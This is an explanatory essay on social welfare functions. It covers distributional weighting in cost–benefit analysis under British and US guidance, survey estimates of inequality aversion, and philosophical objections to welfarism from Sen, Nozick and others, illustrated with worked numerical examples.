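Some ideas of fairness are compatible with the requirement of consistency. The functions F₁ to Fₙ may differ between people, so a government can give more weight to someone who grew up poor, as long as the tax cannot change that background. Sher also cites the economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who argue that fairness can guide the choice of utility numbers, for example when someone picks the reference level for equivalent income.

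Sher suggests letting fairness compete with people's preferences. Under a policy midway between P and Q, Rosa and Sam would each pay £250 and be exactly as well off as before. Someone who objects to unequal taxes could rank this policy above both P and Q. That ranking contains no cycle, but it violates Pareto indifference.

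## How do welfare functions change cost–benefit analysis?

Officials deciding whether to build a bypass or restrict a chemical usually use cost–benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each of a decision's effects on people and adds up the values. A welfare function can change this analysis in two ways. Analysts can attach weights to the money values, or they can replace them with direct estimates of each person's welfare.

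### What the ordinary method counts

Economists value a benefit at the most people would pay for it, and a harm at the least they would accept to put up with it. Suppose each of 1,000 commuters would pay up to £100 for a bypass, and each of 200 residents would need at least £300 to put up with its noise. The benefits come to £100,000 and the harm to £60,000, so the road is worth building if it costs less than £40,000.

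*From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* (Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, 2025) credits cost–benefit analysis with respecting people's own judgement of what is good for them and putting very different effects on one scale. But what people would pay depends on how much they have, and adding up those amounts treats a pound as equally valuable whoever gains or loses it. An analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy challenges counting a poor person's willingness to pay $100 the same as Elon Musk's, since he would hardly notice the money.

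Governments already depart from standard cost–benefit analysis when they value the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 workers wants an extra $1,200 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed. Together they want $12 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Richer people would pay more to avoid the same risk, so the standard method would put a higher value on their lives, but US agencies use one figure of roughly this size for everybody.

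### Deriving a weight

Suppose social welfare is the sum of utilities, everyone has the same utility function, and marginal utility falls by η per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. For someone with income y, an extra pound then adds k × y^(−η) units of utility, where k is a constant. Dividing by the same expression for the median income, m, removes k:

weight = y^(−η) ÷ m^(−η) = (y ÷ m)^(−η).

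A household on the median income has a weight of 1, so the weighted total is in pounds to a median household.

Suppose the median is £30,000 and η is 1.3. A project gives £100 to Rosa's household, which has £15,000, and takes £150 from Tess's, which has £60,000. The unweighted total is −£50. Rosa's weight is 0.5^(−1.3), or 2.46, and Tess's is 2^(−1.3), or 0.41. With these weights, the gain counts as £246 and the loss as £61, so the weighted total is about +£185.

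| η | Rosa's weight | Tess's weight | Weighted total | Largest loss to Tess that £100 for Rosa would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −£50 | £100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +£125 | £400 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | +£185 | £606 |
| 1.6 | 3.03 | 0.33 | +£254 | £919 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | +£363 | £1,600 |

This project passes for any η above about 0.29, so we would approve it under almost any of the usual estimates. For a project that costs Tess £800, the choice of estimate matters a great deal.

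The weights work only for small changes. If Rosa's income doubled to £30,000, her initial weight would value the £15,000 gain at about £37,000. But each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before, and adding up these declining values gives about £23,000.

These weights reflect only the falling marginal utility of money. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg distinguish these "utility weights" from weights that express a concern for equity. A prioritarian needs both kinds, combined as in the marginal welfare weights of tax theory. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes the combined weight proportional to g′ × u′, where g′ is the slope of the curve g at the person's level of welfare and u′ is the person's marginal utility of income.

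### Official practice in Britain and the United States

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending and regulation, gives the formula with an exponent of 1.3, which it attributes to a review of international evidence. To calculate a group's weight, analysts adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, divide the national median by the group's median, and raise the result to the power 1.3. They may use weights, and are expected to estimate effects on welfare when redistribution is an aim of the project or its distributional effects are very large. If they use weights, they must also show the unweighted figures.

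Ministers can still reject a project whose weighted total is good. The UK government defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also takes account of risks, effects that can't be valued in money and the cost to the public sector. It also tells officials not to reject projects merely because the ratio of benefits to costs falls below a threshold.

Another part of the same guidance uses a different number to compare benefits now with benefits to people in the future, who will probably be richer. This comparison also depends on how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an elasticity of 1.0, after citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With 1.0, the project for Rosa and Tess scores +£125 instead of +£185. There may be a practical reason for the difference, but it is hard to think of an ethical reason for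 using two numbers.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president, revised its guidance, Circular A-4, on 9 November 2023. The new circular allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income and set the elasticity at 1.4. If the median household income is $75,000, a household with an income of $25,000 has a weight of about 4.7, and one with an income of $1 million has a weight below 0.03. A rule could therefore cost the $1 million household $37 for every dollar it gave a median household and still have a small positive weighted net benefit.

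The office told agencies not to apply the weights to deaths if they already valued every life equally. If the amount people would pay for safety rises by 1.4 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, and the weight falls by 1.4 per cent, the two changes cancel and the weighted value of a life is the same at every income. But if willingness to pay rises only in proportion to income, preventing a death among people on $25,000 should count for about 1.55 times as much as among people on $75,000. The exemption therefore depends on an empirical claim about willingness to pay that may be false, although few people would want an agency to publish different values for lives at different incomes.

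The circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the version of 17 September 2003. The office did so in February, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Hammitt notes that the 2003 version does not endorse weighting.

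### Three American rules

*Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland 2025) describes a way to apply weights without knowing what a rule is worth to each household. The method requires only a quantity proportional to that value, such as how much of a product each household buys. Daniel Acland worked at the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024 and took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register.

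Suppose one household buys 3 bottles of a talcum powder and has a weight of 2, another buys 1 bottle and has a weight of 0.5, and a new testing rule raises the price by an unknown amount. The weighted cost is (3 × 2) + (1 × 0.5) = 6.5 times the price rise, and the unweighted cost is 4 times the price rise. The ratio of the two, which Acland calls the population weight, is 1.625 whatever the price rise is. The agency multiplies its ordinary estimate of the total cost by this ratio to get the weighted cost.

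He uses only utility weights. He keeps them between 0.2 and 5 because effects on the poorest households could otherwise swamp effects on everyone else, but he admits that these limits are arbitrary.

An analysis of the talc rule found a population weight of 1.397 on the benefits to consumers and 1.957 on their costs. Consumers received the benefits and paid the costs, but the households that paid most were poorer than those that gained most. If the benefits were $10 million and the costs $9 million, weighting would turn them into about $14 million and $17.6 million, and the rule would fail the cost–benefit test. So weights can matter even when the same group pays for a rule and benefits from it.

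For the talc rule, the weight on the cost to firms was 1.032, so weighting slightly increased that cost. Acland thinks people generally assume that weighting will shrink it, because it falls on wealthy shareholders. Non-profit organisations hold almost 40 per cent of American shares, and if their work benefits the whole population evenly, a loss to them has a weight of 2.044. Assuming instead that a university's endowment benefits its graduates would probably give a much lower weight.

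His second case was a proposed rule to protect workers from heat. The agency had estimated benefits of $9.2 billion and costs of $7.8 billion, a ratio of 1.18. Weights of 1.019 on the benefits and 0.938 on the costs raise the ratio only to about 1.3. Many workers in hot jobs live in middle-income households.

The third was a proposed rule to raise the pay of teachers in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. Teachers would gain $1.18 billion and taxpayers would pay $1.89 billion. The teachers' weight was 0.713, lower than Acland expected, because many of them live with someone who earns much more. The taxpayers' weight was 0.509. Acland reports a weighted benefit of $980 million against a cost of $960 million, so the rule breaks even. But 0.713 × $1.18 billion is $840 million, which leaves the rule about $120 million short, so either the weight or the total must be wrong. A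 benefit of only $29 million to the children's households, whose weight is 4.173, would close the gap.

An advocate of weights would not have chosen any of the three results in advance, which counts in the method's favour. *Practical issues in conducting distributional weighting in benefit‐cost analysis* (Acland and Greenberg, 2025) applies weights to several more real policies in response to the complaint that weighting is too difficult.

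Some shortcuts give inaccurate weights, however. Because the weight rises steeply at low incomes, the weight at the middle of an income band is lower than the average weight across it. If the national median income is £30,000, η = 1.3, and a group's incomes are spread evenly between £10,000 and £30,000, the weight at £20,000 is 1.69 but the average weight is 1.95. British officials introduce this error when they calculate a group's weight from its median income.

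Weighting only the benefits or only the costs can also mislead. For three households on £15,000, £30,000 and £60,000, the average weight is 1.29. A project that gives each of them £10 has an average weighted benefit of £12.90, which appears to justify a public cost of £12 a head. But if each household pays that £12, the average weighted cost is £15.50. *Equity weighting increases valuations when using real-world data* (Burlile and Maniloff, 2024) also found an average weight above one in a realistic case.

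### Working out whole lives

Weighted analysis starts from what people would pay, whereas Matthew Adler's full method starts from descriptions of their lives. An analyst describes how each person's life would go with and without the policy, including income, health and length of life. She gives each life a welfare number on a scale that is comparable across people, then applies a welfare function to the two lists of numbers. *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* (Adler 2016) presents weights as a practical way to carry out this method, and contrasts the method with the compensation tests usually used to justify cost–benefit analysis.

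The full method can reveal disagreements that income weights hide. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two treatments. One lets Rosa live to 71 instead of 70, and the other lets Tess live to 81 instead of 80. Rosa has £15,000 in every year of her life and Tess has £60,000. We can measure a year's welfare as the logarithm of income in thousands of pounds, so that a year on £1,000 counts as zero, and lifetime welfare as the sum over the years. These figures are invented, but Ferranna and colleagues also add up welfare year by year to build their weights.

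| | Treating Rosa | Treating Tess |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's lifetime welfare without treatment | 189.6 | 327.5 |
| Patient's lifetime welfare with treatment | 192.3 | 331.6 |
| Ordinary analysis: what the patient would pay over her life | about £40,000 | about £240,000 |
| Weighted analysis (η = 1, median £30,000) | about £80,000 | about £120,000 |
| Utilitarian: rise in the sum of welfare | 2.7 | 4.1 |
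| Prioritarian: rise in the sum of logarithms of welfare | 0.0142 | 0.0124 |

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis favours Tess by six to one. The utilitarian function still favours her, but by three to two, because a year on £60,000 is better than a year on Rosa's lower income. The weighted analysis gives the same ratio because its weights come from the same utility function. The prioritarian function favours Rosa because her life is both shorter and poorer. An agency that puts the same value on every year of life would rank the two equally.

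Many people will find the utilitarian conclusion repugnant, and choosing a higher η doesn't fix the problem. Adding up welfare favors whoever gains more, even if the other person has a worse life. The prioritarian conclusion is also open to doubt, because it would reverse if g were the square root function, and it depends on which level of welfare we count as zero.

The two functions give much closer results for small changes in income. With η still at 1.3, the zero of welfare again at £1,000 a year and the logarithm for g, the project that gave Rosa £100 and cost Tess £150 scores about +£228 for a prioritarian and +£185 for a utilitarian, so both approve of it.

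Ferranna and colleagues think analysts should supply both utilitarian and prioritarian weights and let policymakers choose between them. They report that weights approximating a prioritarian function have rarely been used in practice, although the British weights and the 2023 American weights approximate a utilitarian function. One reason is that the full method requires much more information. It needs the joint distribution of income, health and length of life, while ordinary analysis can often use totals.

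### Should redistribution be left to taxes?

Many economists accept that a pound is worth more to the poor but still oppose distributional weights. They mainly argue that the tax system is a better way to redistribute.

The earlier project gives Rosa £100 and costs Tess £150. If the government builds it and also changes their taxes so that Rosa pays £100 more and Tess pays £150 less, both are exactly as well off as before, but the treasury is £50 short. If the project had cost Tess only £80, offsetting both effects through taxes would have left the treasury with £20 to share out. So when taxes adjust in this way, the unweighted total is positive for exactly the projects that can make everyone better off, and anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should accept it as a test.

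If the aim is to help Rosa at Tess's expense, the government could instead tax Tess £150 and give Rosa what is left. This is better than the project unless more than a third of the money is lost in the transfer.

A project can discourage work, just as taxes do. Someone who moves from Rosa's income to Tess's gives up a benefit of £100 and takes on a cost of £150, so the move pays £250 less than it would without the project. A tax that took £250 would have the same effect. Anyone who applies weights should count this loss, which the 2023 circular left out.

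This is a strong argument about what a government that controls every policy should do, but it depends on the tax change happening. The agency that writes a rule about talc has no power over income tax, and legislatures rarely pass a tax bill to offset a safety standard. If nobody adjusts the taxes, Tess loses and Rosa gains. The fact that a different policy could have done better doesn't show whether this rule is better than no rule, which is also why the compensation tests failed.

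Textbooks offer a second defence, which the Center on Global Energy Policy calls the "CBA Story". It holds that people who lose from one project will gain from another, so gains and losses even out over many projects. But the ordinary method always gives more influence to people who can pay more, so gains and losses don't fall at random and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

The incentive argument for leaving redistribution to the tax system is also weaker when a benefit doesn't depend on income. A rule that protects roofers from heat helps a roofer whether or not he earns more next year, but he could lose a subsidy that goes only to the poor if he earned more.

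### Who chooses the number?

Other critics object to the weights themselves. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the weights proposed in 2023. In a public comment on the draft, George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2023) argued that weights look like science to policymakers when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers".

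The value of η is uncertain. Acland cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0, over which the largest loss to Tess that a £100 gain for Rosa could justify rises from about £530 to £1,600. This gives an administration some room to choose a value that produces the result it wants.

Estimates of η vary widely, but Hammitt thinks there is a deeper problem, because each of the usual estimation methods rests on an assumption that the data cannot test. One method infers η from how people behave towards risk, and assumes that utilities describing choices among lotteries also measure welfare, which Sen questioned in response to Harsanyi. Another uses life-satisfaction surveys and assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. A third infers η from income tax rates and assumes that legislators set them to maximise a utilitarian sum of welfare. Acland and Greenberg regard the size of η as a technical question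 and the choice of welfare function as the ethical one, but Hammitt replies that both require judgement.

But the critics' alternative of adding up pounds without weights also implies a value for η. It gives everybody a weight of 1, which is what the formula produces when η is 0. No estimate that Acland or the British Treasury cites is close to 0.

The British rule that officials must show both totals partly answers the complaint about buried judgements. A minister who sees −£50 next to +£185 can tell that the case for the project depends entirely on who gains. Officials could help further by reporting the value of η at which the total turns from negative to positive, which is 0.29 for this project.

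## How much inequality aversion do people express when asked?

An isoelastic welfare function requires a value for ε, and a government could ask the public to choose it. Layard and Oparina tried this in August 2025 with a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults from the polling company YouGov. Most earlier surveys had asked about incomes, but this one asked about life-satisfaction scores, which Layard and Oparina treat as utility. The answers therefore cannot merely reflect the fact that an extra pound matters less to the rich.

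### What one more point is worth

Layard and Oparina's respondents rated their own lives and learned how people across the country usually answer. They then said how important it is to raise someone else's life rating by one point from different starting points. Layard and Oparina fixed the value of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents set a dial between 0 and 100 for each higher step. The steps began at 2 because only about 1 per cent of people in the UK report a lower score.

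| Rise in life satisfaction | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Isoelastic curve with ε = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The best-fitting ε was 0.48, close to the value of 0.5 at which societies are ranked by the sum of the square roots of people's scores. The curve matches the answers at both ends of the scale but is too low in the middle. The estimate depends on treating a score of 0 as zero welfare. If the scale ran from 1 to 11, the same fall from 100 to 49 would imply an ε of about 0.59 instead of 0.47.

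Layard and Oparina illustrate the weights with two policies that cost the same. One raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second policy adds more points in total, but the first scores higher under the median weights, by 100,000 to 75,000.

Many respondents struggled with the question. Among the 21 per cent who said it made no sense to them, ε was −0.10, and among the 27 per cent who said it made complete sense, ε was 0.61. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which could reflect either utilitarian views or confusion about how to use the dials. Layard and Oparina therefore suspect that 0.48 understates the public's aversion to inequality. Excluding confused respondents would raise the figure, but it would also give more weight to better-educated people, who found the question clearer.

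People's own lives seem to affect their answers. Those who rated their lives at 10 had an ε of 0.14, compared with about 0.5 for those who rated them 7 or below. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because people in the richest households were more averse to inequality than people in the poorest (0.54 compared with 0.44).

### Gambles with whole lives

A smaller study found much stronger aversion (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*). The researchers described five imaginary lives to 300 UK adults. The best life had a job the person loved, close friends and plenty of sport, and the worst had illness, loneliness and unpaid bills. The median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

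Respondents then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one set of questions, the choice was a medical decision about their own life. In the other, they acted as policymakers and chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that gave some people a better life and others a worse one. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

Suppose the equal policy gives everyone 6 and the unequal one gives 8 to the winners and 4 to the losers. The survey first offered a 1 in 2 chance of losing, then 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and so on down to 1 in a million, until the respondent accepted the unequal policy. Someone who is indifferent between the policies when the chance of losing is p thinks the fall from 6 to 4 matters (1 − p) ÷ p times as much as the rise from 6 to 8. If a respondent refuses 1 in 2 but accepts 1 in 5, that ratio is between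 1 and 4, and Cooper and colleagues recorded it as 2.2.

Without the gambles that involved death, the median ratio was 2.2 for people's own lives and 4.0 for policies. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents showed aversion to inequality, and 73 per cent were at least as averse to inequality in society as to risk in their own lives.

With a ratio of 4, if a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 4 to 6 is worth 25, one from 6 to 8 about 6, and one from 8 to 10 less than 2. Other ways of combining the answers, which Cooper supplied to Layard and Oparina, give 7.4 or 12.8 for the rise from 8 to 10. Layard and Oparina's survey gives more than 50. Based on its medians, raising 1,850 people from 8 to 10 is as good as raising 1,000 from 2 to 4. Based on the gambles, it would take between about 8,000 and 64,000 people, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 1.8 to 3.5.

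### Why the gambles give higher figures

Attitudes to risk probably explain part of the gap. Someone choosing a policy without knowing how it will affect them is also choosing a gamble for themselves, and the people who avoided risk in their own lives also tended to avoid inequality in society (the correlation was 0.62). A dial involves no risk. It also takes nothing from anybody, whereas the losers in a gamble end up with less than they could have had for certain, and people often mind losses more than they value equal gains.

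People also tend to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are. Using a formula from earlier experiments, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a typical person treats a one-in-a-million chance as if it were 1 in 500, though nobody has measured this for chances below 1 in 100. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45. Without correcting for this tendency, the equal level that respondents would find just as good as the actual distribution was between 0.46 and 1.76 points lower, depending on the calculation. The correction reduces the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

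The coarse list of odds adds further error. A person who would accept a 40 per cent chance of losing has a true ratio of 1.5, but the survey records 2.2. Over the three steps from the lowest gain to the highest, a ratio of 1.5 makes the lowest gain worth 3.4 times the highest, and a ratio of 2.2 makes it worth more than 10 times. The error can also go the other way, because the survey records a true ratio of 3.5 as 2.2.

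The dials have a different weakness. People can easily rate one improvement half as important as another without accepting that two people should get the lesser improvement before one person gets the greater. The gambles at least make people face a trade-off, although their attitudes to risk also affect their choices.

### Transfers and imaginary societies

Studies of income show the same split. According to Layard and Oparina, leaky-bucket questions about transfers usually imply an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, while choices between a society that is richer on average and one that is more equal imply values from 1 to over 3.

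Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, put both questions to the same Finns, so any difference between the answers cannot come from asking different kinds of people. They posted a questionnaire to 3,000 people, and 45 per cent replied. One question proposed raising taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month to help people with less than €800. Of every €100 raised, €50, €25, €6 or €1.50 would reach the poor, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Even at €50, only 30 per cent were in favour and 36 per cent were against, which implies a median ε below 0.5.

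In the other question, respondents compared two sets of wages. In one version, a low, a middle and a high earner would get €1,540, €2,580 and €4,340 a month under the first set, and €1,570, €2,340 and €3,480 under the second. The second set is more equal, and gives the low earner €30 a month more and the middle earner €240 less. Even so, 58 per cent chose it and 19 per cent chose the first, which implies a median ε above 3.

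Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages but oppose unconditional payments to those who don't work. A simpler possible explanation is that people prefer what they are used to. The more equal wages were close to Finland's actual wages, although the questionnaire did not mention this, and rejecting the transfer left things as they were. People with this preference would look strongly opposed to inequality in the wage question and indifferent to it in the transfer question.

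The amounts in the transfer question also had surprisingly little effect on support, which fell only from 30 to 24 per cent when the amount reaching the poor fell from €50 to €1.50. Many people seem to have been answering a general question about taxing the rich.

A larger American study, *Who Should Get Money?*, showed about 4,000 adults the incomes of two real people and had them choose between ways of moving money from the richer to the poorer. For example, they could take $500 from one and give $500 to the other, or take $1,375 and give only $625. For most participants the stakes were real, because the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. The average answers imply an ε of 0.34, so a dollar for one person counts as much as about 79 cents for someone with half the income. The paper gives 66 cents, apparently because it applies the elasticity as if a doubling were a small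 change.

The estimate of inequality aversion varied widely with the set-up. It was 0.37 when the choice involved taking money from the richer person, 0.51 when the same final amounts were described as gifts to both people, 0.76 when the payments were purely hypothetical, and 0.07 in one version that showed income brackets instead of exact incomes. Capozza and Srinivasan recommend using a range of 0.3 to 0.6.

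| Study | Respondents | Choice | Implied ε for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues, 1999 | Students in two countries | Leaky transfers | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Finnish public | Leaky transfers | Below 0.5 |
| *Who Should Get Money?* | American public | Transfers between two people | 0.34 |
| Carlsson and colleagues, 2005 | Swedish students | Whole societies | 1 to 2 |
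| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Finnish public | Sets of wages | Above 3 |

The low estimates are also odd because a utilitarian who uses the British Treasury's exponent of 1.3 has an ε of 1.3 for income, even with no aversion to inequality of welfare. People who answer as if ε were 0.3 are less egalitarian about income than that utilitarian. They may doubt that the poor gain so much more from a pound, or think the rich have some claim to what they earned. In either case, their answers don't measure aversion to inequality of welfare.

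### An average that depends on the method

Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, asked people in England to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. In one version, they chose between a society with incomes from £20,000 to £100,000, averaging £60,000, and one with incomes from £30,000 to £70,000, averaging £50,000. In the health version, the societies differed in life expectancy. The paper measures inequality aversion as the percentage of income a person would give up to reduce inequality by 1 per cent, which isn't the same as ε. This measure averaged 1.50 for income and 0.92 for health in the 2016 survey, and 0.84 for income and 0.81 for health in a 2017 survey with follow-up questions.

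Most people appeared either strongly averse to inequality or strongly in favour of it, which the averages don't show. Much of this split comes from the calculation. Someone who picks the more equal society above must have a value over 0.36, but the answer doesn't show how far over. Costa-Font and Cowell assumed that values lie between −10 and 10 and used the midpoint of the possible range, so that choice counts as 5.18 and the opposite choice as about −4.8. If they had set the limits at −5 and 5, the same answers would count as about 2.7 and −2.3, and the average would be much lower. The survey is better evidence that more people chose the equal society than of how much they would give up for it.

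### Can a survey choose the welfare function?

Layard and Oparina say that science cannot determine how egalitarian a welfare function should be, but that politicians need to know what the public thinks. This is a reasonable position for a government that has to use some number. If it doesn't ask the public, it will probably use an economist's assumption or the weights implied by existing taxes. The answers are also informative. Epper et al. found that people's measured inequality aversion is linked to their support for redistribution and to the charitable donations in their official records. In *Who Should Get Money?*, people's weights predicted their support for redistribution about as well as their political party did.

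The main objection is that a median opinion is not a moral argument. If most people gave no weight to the suffering of an unpopular minority, a survey could accurately show this without giving anyone a reason to ignore the minority. Philosophers who appeal to surveys face a similar difficulty. *Empirical and Armchair Ethics* (Bognar 2012) questions whether surveys about health care support the argument against prioritarianism that Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve based on them.

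Supporters of surveys can accept all this and say that they are concerned with who has the authority to decide, not with who is right. That answers the objection, but it raises the question of whether a survey has any authority. Acland and Greenberg think judgements about equity belong to democratically accountable decision makers. Layard and Oparina's respondents spent about ten minutes on the subject, and voters can't remove them. Their answers are useful evidence for a minister, who still has to make the choice and defend it.

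The design of a survey can decide which state ranks first, even if the designer expresses no view about equality. A minister who wants to follow the public therefore still has to choose which answer to follow. For Rosa, Sam and Tess, the best state changes from A to B at an ε of about 0.46, and from B to C at about 2.2. Layard and Oparina's estimate of 0.48 only just puts B first. It excludes answers of zero, because zero has no logarithm, and including them lowers the estimate to 0.42, which puts A first. Estimates from the gambles put B or C first.

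Some people's views don't fit an isoelastic function. In a web experiment, *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) found that the median person's preferences almost perfectly match a function based on the Gini index, which depends on people's ranks in the distribution. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that a large fraction of participants across many studies reject the Pigou–Dalton principle, and that people answer differently behind a veil of ignorance than as a social planner.

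*Why Object to Inequalities in Health and Well Being*, which used discussion groups and interviews about an imaginary island, found that some participants preferred an equal distribution even when, on the figures they were given, this violated the Pareto principle. No value of ε can represent that view. But they mentioned fairness and social cohesion, so some may have thought inequality would harm the islanders in ways the figures left out.

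The economist Charles Manski argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that welfare functions should express the variety of people's actual preferences over social states. The median of 0.34 hides that variety, including the about 35 per cent of the Americans in *Who Should Get Money?* who gave more weight to richer people than to poorer ones. Reporting how a policy fares under several values of ε would at least show when the disagreement matters.

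Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about agreement because they found no relationship between people's politics and their aversion to inequality in life satisfaction, though with fewer than 300 people they could have missed a weak one. Political differences are clear when the question is about money. Republicans in the American study favoured the poor less strongly than others did.

People might agree with each other more, or at least give answers they stand by, if they saw what their answers imply. Capozza and Srinivasan (2025), in *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2*, registered an experiment in which some participants must also choose between the final incomes that their decisions would produce. If the two choices conflict, participants must reconsider before continuing. An answer that people still accept after this kind of check would be a better guide to their ethics than their first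 answer.

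## Should anything besides individual welfare count?

Some respondents to these surveys seem to care about things besides how well off everyone is, such as how a gap between rich and poor came about. A welfare function cannot represent such views, because its only input is a list of utilities.

A welfarist must rank two states equally if each person has the same utility in both, even if people are freer or more fairly treated in one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this condition, called Pareto indifference, is only half of welfarism. It excludes other facts about the states, such as how much freedom people have, but it still lets a government give Rosa extra weight because she has a disability, which is a fact about a person. Welfarists exclude facts of that kind too, through the independence condition in the welfarism theorem.

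### Redistribution and torture

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) recounts a case that Sen used against welfarism. Suppose Rosa is poor, Tess is rich, and their utilities are (4, 10). If the government taxes Tess to help Rosa, their utilities become (8, 7). If it instead lets Rosa torture Tess, Rosa enjoys it so much that their utilities are again (8, 7). Because the utilities are the same, a welfarist must rank the torture and the tax equally. The sum of utilities and leximin both rank the torture above doing nothing.

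The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by calling such cases unrealistic, since no real sadist gains that much pleasure. But Chang points out that the pleasure doesn't have to be intense, because for any given strength of hatred, there is some number of bigots whose combined satisfaction outweighs the suffering of a small minority. This objection applies to any social welfare function that adds up utilities, whether or not it transforms them first. It doesn't apply to leximin if the victims end up worst off.

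Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, excluded antisocial preferences such as malice. If Rosa's enjoyment of the torture doesn't count, the utilities are (4, 7), and the torture is worse than doing nothing. That is the right answer, but correcting the utilities requires knowing why Rosa is happier, and Sen complained that welfarists ignore this information.

A better reply, from Blackorby and colleagues, is to measure well-being comprehensively, counting liberty, autonomy and good human relationships as parts of a person's lifetime well-being. Torture damages Tess's life in more ways than a tax does, so in practice the two states will hardly ever have the same utilities. Sen can still stipulate that the 7 already includes all of this, and anyone who still thinks the torture is worse has then rejected welfarism.

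### Does it matter how a distribution came about?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to start from whatever distribution they consider just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argued that if the starting point was just and everyone paid willingly, the unequal result is also just. If Chamberlain had stolen the money and everyone's utility had been the same, a welfarist would have to judge the two results equally good.

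A welfarist can explain most of our dislike of theft by its effects, because people who fear thieves save less and live worse. The objection also assumes that people's holdings were just to begin with, and few existing fortunes have a wholly just history. But neither reply covers a theft that nobody discovers and that does no further harm.

Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, however states are ranked, rather than as a factor in the ranking. A welfarist could accept such limits and rank only the states that a government can permissibly bring about. Blackorby and colleagues allow something similar when they say that people's need to make important choices for themselves restricts which states are feasible.

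### Rights and the Pareto principle

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) found a conflict between rights and the Pareto principle. He wrote that you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are nosey enough to have a view. His best-known example involves two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

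1. Prude should decide whether he reads it or nobody does, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd should decide whether he reads it or nobody does, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

These rankings form a cycle. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. This is a serious problem for welfarists, because every welfare function that increases with each person's utility satisfies the principle.

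Chang replies that people can waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both would be happier than if Lewd read it. This removes the cycle if they make the deal and keep it, but checking whether Prude reads the book would intrude on the privacy that the right protects.

Other critics doubt that rights belong in a ranking. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Rosa wants to wear the same colour shirt as Sam, and Sam wants to wear a different one. Whatever they wear, one of them would rather change, so a ranking that follows each person's preference about their own shirt puts every outcome below another, in a cycle. According to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), as the encyclopedia reports, both rights are respected as long as each person chooses their own shirt, whatever the result. On this view, a right determines who decides, and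 a welfare function can still rank the outcomes.

### One list of numbers, several stories

When Rosa and Sam shared 125 loaves, any amount of bread gave Sam twice the utility it would give Rosa. Maximizing total utility gave Rosa 25 loaves, and maximin gave her 100. A welfarist needs no further information to judge these divisions, but most people would want to know why Rosa gets less utility from bread.

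In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argued against maximizing the sum of utilities, using the case of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard". Maximizing the sum would also give the disabled person less income, which would make their disadvantage worse. Sen added that a disabled person may gain more than others from extra money, but his point was that maximizing the sum does not protect those who don't.

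John Rawls objected more generally that utilitarians apply one person's reasoning to a whole society. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, because the same person gets both. In a society, Rosa may bear the loss while Sam gets the gain. Harsanyi and Hare answered that adding up utilities gives equal weight to equal interests. Sen replied that equal weight is ambiguous when people differ. It could mean that an extra loaf does each person the same amount of good, or that they end up equally well off. Rawls's objection is strong against adding up utilities, but it doesn't count against welfarism, because leximin is also welfarist and doesn't add them up.

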